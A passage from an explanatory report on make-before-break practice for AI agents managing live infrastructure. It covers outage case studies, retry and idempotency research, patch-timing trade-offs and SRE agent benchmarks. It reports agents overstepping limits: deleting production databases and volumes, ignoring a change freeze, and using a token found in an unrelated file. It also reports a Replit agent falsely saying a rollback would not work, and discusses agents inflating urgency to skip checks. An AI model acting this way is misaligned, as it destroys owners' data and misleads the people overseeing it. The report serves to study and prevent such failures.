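| 4 | Continues down its list | Deletes plan 100 for being too old | None |

The deletion removed every address for the region's main DynamoDB name. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so the automation couldn't repair the damage. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS 50 minutes later and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

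Every update was a transaction, so no address received half a plan, but an old plan could still replace a newer one. The spare Enactors that AWS had added for resilience made this race possible.

The outage would have been prevented if the first Enactor had compared plan numbers again as it wrote each record, or if the clean-up had confirmed that no address was using plan 100. Instead, the clean-up assumed the plan was unused because it was old. AWS turned off this automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning it back on.

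After DynamoDB recovered, rented servers already running stayed healthy, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones until 1:50 p.m. An agent that removed an old server during those hours, expecting to replace it in a minute, would have had nothing to replace it with. This happened to Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Its automation replaces machines whose credentials have expired, and with no new machines available, some replacements stalled halfway and left their clusters unable to answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair.

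The system that checks the health of load balancers had a similar fault. It put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so its checks sometimes failed on load balancers that were working normally. Automatic failover then removed good capacity. AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

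Two months later, AWS had a much smaller outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. If their account is right, this was a clear case of break-before-make.

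Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorization by default. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, who didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

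These explanations are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the order of the steps would explain why it interrupted service. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have given the same command, but that doesn't tell us how often a person would have done so. Amazon's statement doesn't give the exact command or the recovery steps, so the account of the deletion comes from the newspaper's sources.

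The missing step was to build and check a second environment before deleting the first. Many control planes won't allow two environments with the same name, so the agent has to give the replacement a new name and redirect users to it, which is more work than deleting and recreating the original.

The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to another Amazon AI tool. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

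### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent later told Lemkin it had run `npm run db:push`. In many projects, that command makes the database match the structure described in the code and can drop anything missing from that description. The agent's statement is the only published evidence that it ran this command, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

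heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the agent could do this because Replit used one database for previews, tests and production. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent and did not block the command. The agent ran the command without Lemkin's approval and without first trying it on a copy of the data.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. An owner who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so owners should check the storage system to find out whether data can be restored. The loss was also smaller than the first headlines suggested. Heise online describes the project as a demonstration app, though with real data, and puts Lemkin's lost work at about 100 hours.

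Replit now separates the development and production databases, and its documentation says that the agent can't modify the production one. But when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables. Users can restore data to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page.

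### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Terraform, a widely used tool for building cloud systems, keeps a state file that lists everything it manages, and its commands act on whatever is in that file. Alexey Grigorev lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning data engineering, because the state file changed just before a deletion.

Grigorev tells the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. Claude had advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform, but he had added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

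Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it started to do one at a time. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

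The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev let it run. That reasoning fitted the agent's earlier state file, but with the new file the same command applied to the live database, network and load balancers.

Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform commands with automatic approval, which skips the pause where Terraform lists what it will delete and waits for confirmation. No one read that list, which would have included the production database.

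The automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS support found one that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also covered the incident, but the detailed sequence of events comes from Grigorev. He blames himself, which makes his account somewhat more credible than one that blames a supplier.

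Grigorev now runs Terraform himself and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. The process deletes the previous night's copy only after running the query, so his backup test follows make-before-break.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an agent deleted the volume that held the company's production database. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

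The company's founder published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` command with the volume's ID. This took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything.

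Railway confirms the command, the token and the lack of any delay. The staging task, the unrelated file and the nine seconds come only from Crane's account.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says narrower tokens existed. According to Abdelwahab, the process of creating a token didn't make that choice obvious, so Crane ended up with one for the whole account.

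Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both, and he quoted Railway's documentation to support this. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data. But Crane had no answer for more than 30 hours, and in the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup. Car rental companies had no record of bookings for customers who were already at the counter.

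The agent had not looked up what was using the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, but nothing in either account suggests that it checked.

People make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one through the same API (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website, so Railway knew about the gap before the agent encountered it.

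### What make-before-break would have stopped

An agent that followed make-before-break would not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment until another was working. The rule would probably also have prevented the Replit loss, because expand-and-contract removes the old structure last.

In the other two cases, the agent treated its target as surplus. It took the target for a set of duplicates at DataTalks.Club and for a test volume at PocketOS. Surplus resources don't need replacements, so an agent could have always followed the instruction "create the replacement first" and still deleted both databases.

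Checking before the break that nothing still depends on the original would have caught them. For a database, this can be as simple as looking for open connections or a write in the last ten minutes, either of which means it is not a forgotten duplicate. A database that serves one monthly job would still pass as unused. The agent should run the check on the exact ID in the command, because its description of the target may be wrong.

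These incidents became public because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often agents delete the wrong thing, but better evidence about recovery. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back from copies the agent hadn't destroyed, and none of them knew at first that those copies could be restored. Their recoveries depended more on their suppliers' backup practices than on any plan of their own.

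### When the reply gets lost

An agent can't always tell whether its command worked. Suppose the shop's agent asks for a fifth payment copy. The control plane creates it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the control plane.

If the agent assumes that adding a copy failed and tries again, it may create a sixth copy, which costs a little money. Repeating a removal is worse. Suppose the agent has five copies in service and sends "remove one copy". If the reply is lost and the agent sends the command again, the shop is left with three copies and no spare at peak load. The agent can avoid this by specifying the result it wants. Commands such as "run four copies" and "delete copy number 2" have the same effect however many times the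 control plane receives them.

A reply can also be wrong. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer's post on Railway's forum, reports that the API confirmed a deletion but the volume was still there afterwards. An agent therefore needs to check the system itself after an important command, whatever reply it gets.

Sah and colleagues measured how agents cope with lost replies. Their main study used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, changing a database's structure and switching traffic in a blue-green deployment. The agent attempted each task twice from the same starting point. In one run everything worked, and in the other the test software carried out the agent's command but suppressed the reply. A separate log recorded what had happened, so an agent that charged a customer twice couldn't pass by reporting success.

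Across 2,880 such pairs, agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In pairs where the fault-free run succeeded, agents recovered from the lost reply 46.7% of the time, with the three recovery methods combined. The simplest method repeats a failed command up to three times, and it produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of all its trials.

The main study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are far weaker than the models behind commercial infrastructure agents. An extension repeated the study with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

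| | Small open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Recovery with plain retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Recovery with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Duplicate effects with plain retry | 53.3% | 58.4% |

The commercial models did no better, and on recovery they did worse. The gap is weak evidence, because there were only 12 tasks and results differed enormously between them. The outcome depended mostly on the service that received the command. With the small models, plain retry always succeeded on the blue-green task, because pointing the router at green twice has the same effect as doing it once. On five tasks where the service had no protection against repeats, plain retry produced a duplicate every time.

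The timing of the failure mattered just as much. On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues also interrupted the commercial models before the change began and partway through it.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

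If nothing has changed yet, retrying is safe and no other method does better. Almost nothing worked once a change was half finished. The exception was the blue-green task, where an agent that checked the current state first found the green service already running, skipped the second deployment, switched the traffic and recovered every time. Checking first was not enough on the other three tasks. In one, an interrupted command had left a lock file that the agent had no approved way to remove.

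Checking first has a weakness that the lost-reply test doesn't reveal. When an agent using this method couldn't see whether the command had worked, it stopped without retrying. This counted as a success because the command had always worked in the test. In a real system the command will sometimes fail, and the agent would then stop with no replacement in place, which is safe as long as it hasn't removed the original.

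### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. An idempotency key is a unique label that gives this property to operations that lack it. The agent's software attaches the key to a request, and the service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without repeating the work.

Keys work only if the service supports them. Only three of the 12 tasks in UndoBench used services that did, and the keys eliminated duplicates in those tasks. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 and repeated the test with the commercial models, recovery rose to 97.2% and there were no duplicates in 960 trials. A better retry instruction would probably produce a smaller improvement.

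Someone also has to decide which requests count as the same. UndoBench computed each key from the contents of the request, so two identical requests in one task counted as one. If the shop's agent needed two new copies and sent "add a copy" twice, it would get only one. But if a language model words a retry slightly differently, the request gets a new key and the service does the work again. It is safer for the surrounding software to create a key for each intended action and save it before sending the request.

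Services also eventually delete idempotency keys, so if an agent resumes a task a week later, its old key may no longer prevent a repeat. A key also doesn't prevent a harmful command from running the first time, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the production volume.

### Compensating actions

When a command has clearly gone wrong and has no direct opposite, the agent can offset it with a compensating action. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic version of this, called a saga, in 1987. Each step of a long task has a prepared compensation, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. If a shop reserves an item, charges a card and then can't ship, it refunds the card and then releases the item.

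A compensation doesn't undo everything the original step caused. Before a refund arrives, the customer's rent payment may have bounced, and other systems may have acted on the charge. Crane's restored database had the same problem on a larger scale. It was missing customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous three months, but the company's payment processor still had their details and kept billing them.

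A compensation can fail, and an agent may not be able to invent one under pressure. UndoBench left sagas, which rely on prepared compensations, out of its comparison because its agents had none to run. To prepare one for a deletion, the agent has to make a copy and prove that it can be restored before sending the command. Some designs, such as the research system STRATUS, only let agents take actions they can undo.

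### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion makes an otherwise irreversible command reversible for a limited time. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab describes a system that marks a volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If no cancellation signal arrives by then, a second process detaches the volume from its services and erases it from the disk. If something goes wrong, the system removes the mark and reports the failure.

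Every route to deletion has to include the delay. In the code that Railway published, a request that lacked the user's identity or a record of the change led to immediate deletion, even if the caller had asked for a delay. Refusing the request would have been safer. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. A delay provides little protection if the agent can shorten or skip it, and the same is true of deletion locks that the agent can remove.

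Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. A missing payment database would become obvious within seconds. But if a volume is used only by a monthly job, that job has about a 7% chance of running within any given 48 hours. The delay should be longer than the longest gap between uses, so at least a month for this volume. At ten cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 500 gigabytes for that long would cost $50.

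Some deletions can't wait. An operator may have a legal duty to erase a customer's personal data by a certain date, or may need the space because a disk is nearly full. If the deletion is delayed, an agent trying to free up space could see that none has been freed and delete something else.

The delay also does not keep the service running. If the agent detaches the live database, payments fail from that moment until someone cancels the deletion, so the shop still needs a working replacement before the agent detaches the old one.

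## When delay or cost argues against overlap

During a make-before-break change, the operator pays for the original and the replacement at the same time. A staged release also takes hours or days, and if the change is a security patch, attackers can exploit the flaw on every machine still waiting for it. This expense and delay are the main argument against a strict rule. However, officials linked outages at several large organizations in November 2026 to the opposite mistake of patching too fast.

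### What the extra capacity costs

Overlap is cheap for the shop. At 50 rollouts a day, running one extra copy for 40 minutes each time adds about 333 copy-hours every ten days, or $333 at a dollar per copy-hour. Removing the old copy first would save that money, but it would cause an average of one five-minute shortfall every ten days, during which about 90,000 payment requests would fail. Many customers would try again, but the lost sales would still cost far more than $333.

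The cost argument is stronger when the unit is large or the interruption is harmless. Replacing a 50-terabyte database may require a second large machine and a day of copying. If nobody uses an internal reporting tool at night, its load D(t) is zero then, so an agent can remove the old copy first and still meet the condition for preserving service. Building a second copy to avoid ten minutes of downtime at that hour would waste money.

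Operators may still buy too little redundancy, because the savings show up on every bill and outages are rare. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* argues that redundancy and careful work are unprofitable in the short term, and that companies are judged on short-term results. An agent told to reduce cloud spending would have the same bias unless its instructions also assigned a monetary cost to lost service.

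### The case for patching immediately

Delay is the stronger objection to overlap. Goldstein (2026) writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that when he was chief information officer of Chicago, and later a hedge fund's technology chief, his teams let patches "bake in", waiting for other organizations to discover whether a fix broke anything. He now considers that a luxury, because AI finds flaws quickly and attackers have AI too. After researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, the US National Security Agency told organizations to patch immediately or go offline. Attackers were exploiting the flaws within days.

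Waiting for others also works only if others go first, whereas a canary doesn't depend on anyone else.

The number of patches has grown as well. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys, quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Goldstein puts the number at nearly 1,100. Installing many patches together saves time but combines their risks. If each of 20 patches has an independent 2% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one does is 33%, and engineers would then have to work out which patch was responsible.

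### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, a day before the air traffic failure. On Monday a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions that involved other banks, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. On Tuesday the NSA lost the use of an internal network for classified messages.

The organizations' own explanations are fairly ordinary. The NSA confirmed only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and mentioned neither AI nor urgent patches. Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with extra traffic and reduced capacity, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft found two bugs, one undetected for three months.

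Most of the evidence linking the outages to hurried patches is secondhand. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that her publication had not verified the Sun's story. The two reports may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard about the same conversations. A congressional official told the Sun that organizations were pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind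 Outages* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches and upgrades in general, saying that "things like this" happen when organizations take systems down to patch them (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The article also quotes Warner, who thought the evidence pointed to legitimate security work but said investigators still needed to "get to the bottom of these incidents".

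| Organization | Its own explanation | Who links the outage to urgent patches |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's spokesperson and unnamed sources |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Warner's spokesperson, speaking of the bank outages, and unnamed sources |
| Microsoft | An old bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity | Officials speaking of the outages in general |
| Apple | An internal update | Officials speaking of the outages in general |

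The best evidence about the banks came a week later, on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan runs one of the affected banks, so his statement carries more weight than an unnamed source's. But the same day, Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). On 3 December, Goldstein still relied on the organizations' own accounts, which he summarized as a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. None of these is clearly an emergency patch.

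Some experts doubt that there was a wave of failures to explain. Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million reports in the US in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But Walker also reports that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI writing or shipping code. AI could still have played an indirect role by finding flaws that people then rushed to fix, but Adam Segal calls this speculation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*.

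Hurried patches probably contributed to the bank outages, since the head of an affected bank says so. The case is weaker for the NSA, although scheduled maintenance can include urgent patches. It is weakest for Microsoft, which mainly blames an old bug.

### Bad implementation or an unavoidable phase

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". In his view, an AI tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. Giving approvers a list of everything that depends on the patched component could be a practical remedy.

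Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees. He told Forlini that companies have to go through a phase of heavy patching. During that phase they can't fully test every update, because there are too many and attackers can exploit known flaws. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

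The amount of work involved is one reason to take Steinhauer seriously. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. A bank doing that much work will make some mistakes even with good procedures.

But companies with many patches to install don't have to install each one everywhere at once. Full testing may be impossible, as Steinhauer's argument shows, but a short canary takes little labor once it is automated. The peak he hopes for may also be a long way off. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects more advanced models to keep finding flaws, according to comments quoted by Slashdot. If Calvin is right, companies can't treat every month as an emergency and need a permanent way to patch quickly and safely.

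### Comparing a bad patch with a late one

An invented example shows when the delay is worth it. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage. Installing it everywhere at once has an expected outage cost of $200,000. A canary on 1% of the system would catch 80% of such faults, and each fault it caught would do only 1% of the damage. The expected cost falls to

0.02 × (0.2 × $10,000,000 + 0.8 × $100,000) = $41,600

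so staging saves about $158,000.

Now suppose that staging takes 24 hours, that half the system is unpatched on average during that time, and that a fully unpatched system has a 0.1% chance per hour of an attack costing $10 million. The expected cost of waiting is

24 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $120,000

Staging costs about $38,000 less than patching everything immediately. If the hourly chance of attack doubles, waiting costs $240,000 and the operator should patch everything immediately. The two choices cost the same when the chance of attack is about 0.13% per hour, and nobody can estimate an attack rate that precisely.

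The other assumptions matter too:

- **Half the system is exposed on average.** If one unpatched machine is enough to let an attacker in, the exposure lasts almost the full 24 hours. That doubles the cost of waiting even if the attack rate stays the same.
- **The attack rate is constant.** In practice it may jump after a patch comes out, because attackers can study the patch to find the hole.
- **An outage and an attack cost the same.** Engineers can often end an outage by removing the patch, but they can't recover stolen customer data.
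- **The patch has a 2% chance of causing the outage.** A hurried patch may be riskier. At 4%, staging would save about $317,000.
- **The canary catches 80% of faults.** The share would be lower for faults that appear only under full load, and a fault in a shared database could harm more than 1% of the system.

The comparison also leaves out a shorter canary. Suppose the operator runs the 1% canary for one hour before patching everything, and this shorter test catches 60% of faults instead of 80%. It would save about $119,000 in outages, and the hour of exposure would cost about $10,000 at the original attack rate. The table shows how much better each method is than patching everything at once.

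| Hourly chance of attack | 24-hour staged release | One-hour canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $98,000 better | $114,000 better |
| 0.1% | $38,000 better | $109,000 better |
| 0.2% | $82,000 worse | $99,000 better |
| 1% | About $1 million worse | $20,000 better |

The one-hour canary is the best option in every row because it keeps three quarters of the benefit with about a twelfth of the exposure. The 60% is a guess, but at an attack rate of 0.1% an hour the canary would be worth running even if it caught only 5% of faults. Immediate release becomes the better choice when the chance of attack passes about 1.2% an hour. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to avoid a 24-hour rollout, but it rarely justifies skipping the canary altogether.

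### What an emergency exception should allow

If attackers are already breaking into similar systems, even an hour's delay may be too long, so a workable rule needs an emergency exception. An exception that is too broad can lead to an outage, as happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, when engineers used the fast route meant for responding to attackers to make a change that could have waited.

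An exception should therefore cover one named patch on named services and expire when the patch is in place or after a fixed time, such as 24 hours. If the work isn't finished by then, someone has to renew the exception. The operator should also count exceptions. If a company declares one every week, its normal process is too slow, and it would do better to shorten the standard canary.

The person who declares the emergency should be responsible for the service and understand what an outage would cost. A security team measured only on how fast it fixes vulnerabilities has little reason to worry about a failed payment system. This person also has to be reachable, so the operator should name a deputy for nights and weekends. At the attack rate in the example, each hour of waiting for an answer costs $10,000, so a six-hour wait would cost about six times as much as the one-hour canary.

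The canary's length is the easiest thing to cut. An operator can also send it more traffic. At the shop's peak, a canary with 10% of requests would receive 3,000 in about half a minute, compared with five minutes at 1%, but a bad patch would affect ten times as many customers each second. The operator could also patch internet-facing machines first and leave internal ones for the ordinary process.

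The shop should still add a patched copy before removing an old one, because this takes only minutes and keeps the spare. It should also keep an automatic stop that triggers when errors rise, and a way to undo the change.

Rolling back a security patch reopens the vulnerability, so the operator should decide before the release starts how to protect the old version if it has to return. The operator might block the requests that attackers would use, or turn off the vulnerable feature. If neither is possible, the safe fallback may be to close the service temporarily, as in the NSA's advice to patch or go offline. The operator can at least choose when to interrupt the service and warn customers.

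### Whether an agent may declare its own emergency

Agents can read security warnings at any hour and act on them faster than people, so there is a case for letting them decide. In the example, treating a real emergency as routine also costs more than rushing unnecessarily. If the true chance of attack is 1% an hour, a 24-hour rollout costs about $1 million more than immediate release, while an unnecessary rush costs at most about $158,000.

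But false emergencies would be much more common. The Straits Times cites Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 flaws, recognizes all 14 that attackers will exploit, and wrongly treats 10% of the rest as urgent. Of the 113 emergencies it declares, 99 (88%) are false. If each rushed change has a 2% chance of causing a major outage, the unnecessary ones cause about two, and a canary would have caught most such outages. The true share of exploited flaws is probably higher than 1.4% because some attacks go unnoticed, but it would have to be several times higher for real emergencies to outnumber false ones.

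An agent told to close security holes may also err toward calling them urgent, because that lets it finish sooner. Goldstein argues for speed, but he warns that an agent "will skip the step that mattered" to deliver the answer its user wants, and he wants a person who understands the system to approve what goes into production. An attacker could exploit this tendency with a fake security warning that persuades the agent to skip the canary.

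An agent should therefore be able to request an exception but not grant one to itself. While it waits for an answer, it can add one patched copy beside the existing ones and start the canary. If the agent has overestimated the urgency, the shop has paid for an extra copy and exposed a few customers to an early patch. People must also be able to declare an emergency when the agent sees none, because underestimating a real threat is so damaging.

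The operator can set conditions in advance for letting the release continue if nobody answers. These might require that a security agency has confirmed that attackers are exploiting the flaw, the affected service is reachable from the internet, and the short canary has passed. Software outside the agent can check all three without relying on the agent's estimate of urgency, provided it gets the warning directly from the agency.

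## Can agents be trained to keep redundancy?

An agent that kept a spare copy by habit would need fewer approvals, and operators could worry less about changes that nobody reviews. Two benchmarks published in 2026 show how agents behave when they repair live systems. Neither scores make-before-break directly, but the results help show what training could improve and what it might teach by accident.

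### Repairing one incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 repair problems on live Kubernetes systems. In each, a program breaks something while simulated customers use the service, for example by setting a wrong network port or making a disk return read errors. The agent investigates with ordinary monitoring tools, submits a written diagnosis, and then tries to end the failure. Another program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

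The best agent, Stratus running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended the failure in 78.5% of runs. Stratus is the research system that takes only actions it can undo. With Kimi K2.5, a cheaper model, it ended the failure in only 40.4% of runs, so tests on cheap models can badly understate what agents can do.

Clark and colleagues also added brief, harmless disturbances, such as restarts of unrelated programs. Stratus with Sonnet then fell to 61.1%. The agents tended to investigate the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they dismissed evidence of the real fault because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. An agent that makes this mistake in the shop could replace a healthy payment copy because it was restarting.

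### Sixty faults in an hour

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SRE-Marathon*. Their software injects about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at once, and removes each after 4 to 12 minutes. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and has to work out which alerts in a growing list belong together.

For every fault, the agent earns a third of a point each for grouping the alerts correctly, naming the faulty service and component, and repairing the fault in time. Each step counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely from the first two steps. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

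| Method | Model | Score | Faults repaired | Degradation level | Changes out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent: fixed rules group the alerts, a model plans repairs | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| Runbook: a fixed action for each alert | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111.0% | 2.8% |
| ORBIT: keeps notes between turns | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 0% | 92.8% | Made no changes |
| RAG: one model call per turn | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 150.5% | 1.5% |
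| ReAct: the model chooses every command | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 100.8% | 34.9% |

The degradation level compares the harm to customers with the harm if nobody had acted. Let q(t) be the number of requests per second, e(t) the share that fail and ℓ(t) the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds. The number of degraded requests is then

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

This D is a total over the whole run, unlike the load D(t) in the capacity condition. If a third of the shop's 900 payments a second fail for five minutes, D is 90,000. The benchmark divides D by the total from a run with the same faults but no agent. If 60,000 requests are harmed in that run, the level is 150%, so customers would have been better off without the agent.

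Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model were above 100%, but some of that is probably chance. ORBIT changed nothing with either model, yet its levels were 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem, a diagnosis method, made only five changes in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and reached 124.3%. Either one of those five changes was very harmful or the measure varies a lot between runs, so levels within about 25 points of 100% are hard to interpret.

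RAG's 150.5% is more likely to reflect real harm. Keep-agent uses the same prompt as RAG and made almost the same number of changes (69, against 68 for RAG). Nearly half of each method's changes hit services with no active fault. Yet Keep-agent's level was 92.1%, so the number of changes doesn't explain the damage.

A change is out of scope if it touches a service that the incident could not have affected. ReAct's out-of-scope rate was 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna and reached 59.3% with Kimi K2.5 on a different fault schedule. When agents chose the right service, they usually chose the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct made 46 changes, 44 of which targeted faults it never repaired.

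A good commercial agent would probably achieve better results than these. Tian and colleagues chose two modest models, kept each run under $8, and deliberately made the schedule harsher than a normal hour. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed active until the end, ReAct repaired half of the faults.

An agent could get a perfect result on both benchmarks while removing old copies of a service before their replacements are running. *SREGym* checks the system once the agent has finished. *SRE-Marathon* counts harmed customers throughout the run, but running a service without a spare for ten minutes harms nobody unless something else fails. Removing an affected service's last spare doesn't count as out of scope either. A score for redundancy might be easy to add, because *SRE-Marathon* already records every change and the system's measurements, which could be used to calculate how many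 spare copies each service had.

### The case for training

Make-before-break has four steps, and developers have already trained models to follow rules that sound harder to learn. OpenAI based a test on a 2026 security incident involving AI agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the later GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes changes ranging from the training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, where the developer adjusts a model toward the attempts at a task that earned the most reward. Because the test is based on one incident, the result is better evidence about that kind of overreach than about others.

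Training also needs thousands of automatic verdicts, which a timestamped log can supply. If the log shows that the agent removed copy 2 at 12:04 and the replacement passed its checks only at 12:14, the agent broke the rule, and no human has to review the run. But the log has to include the control plane's events, because the agent's own commands don't always show the order of events.

Of the claims made for training, the one with the least evidence is that a habit would cover cases nobody foresaw when writing the checks. A program that counts payment copies doesn't help when an agent replaces a security certificate or a firewall rule, but an agent with the right habit would still create and test the new certificate before revoking the old one. Most of the value of training depends on this claim, because a written check is simpler for any case someone has already foreseen.

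### Why a reward for the final state fails

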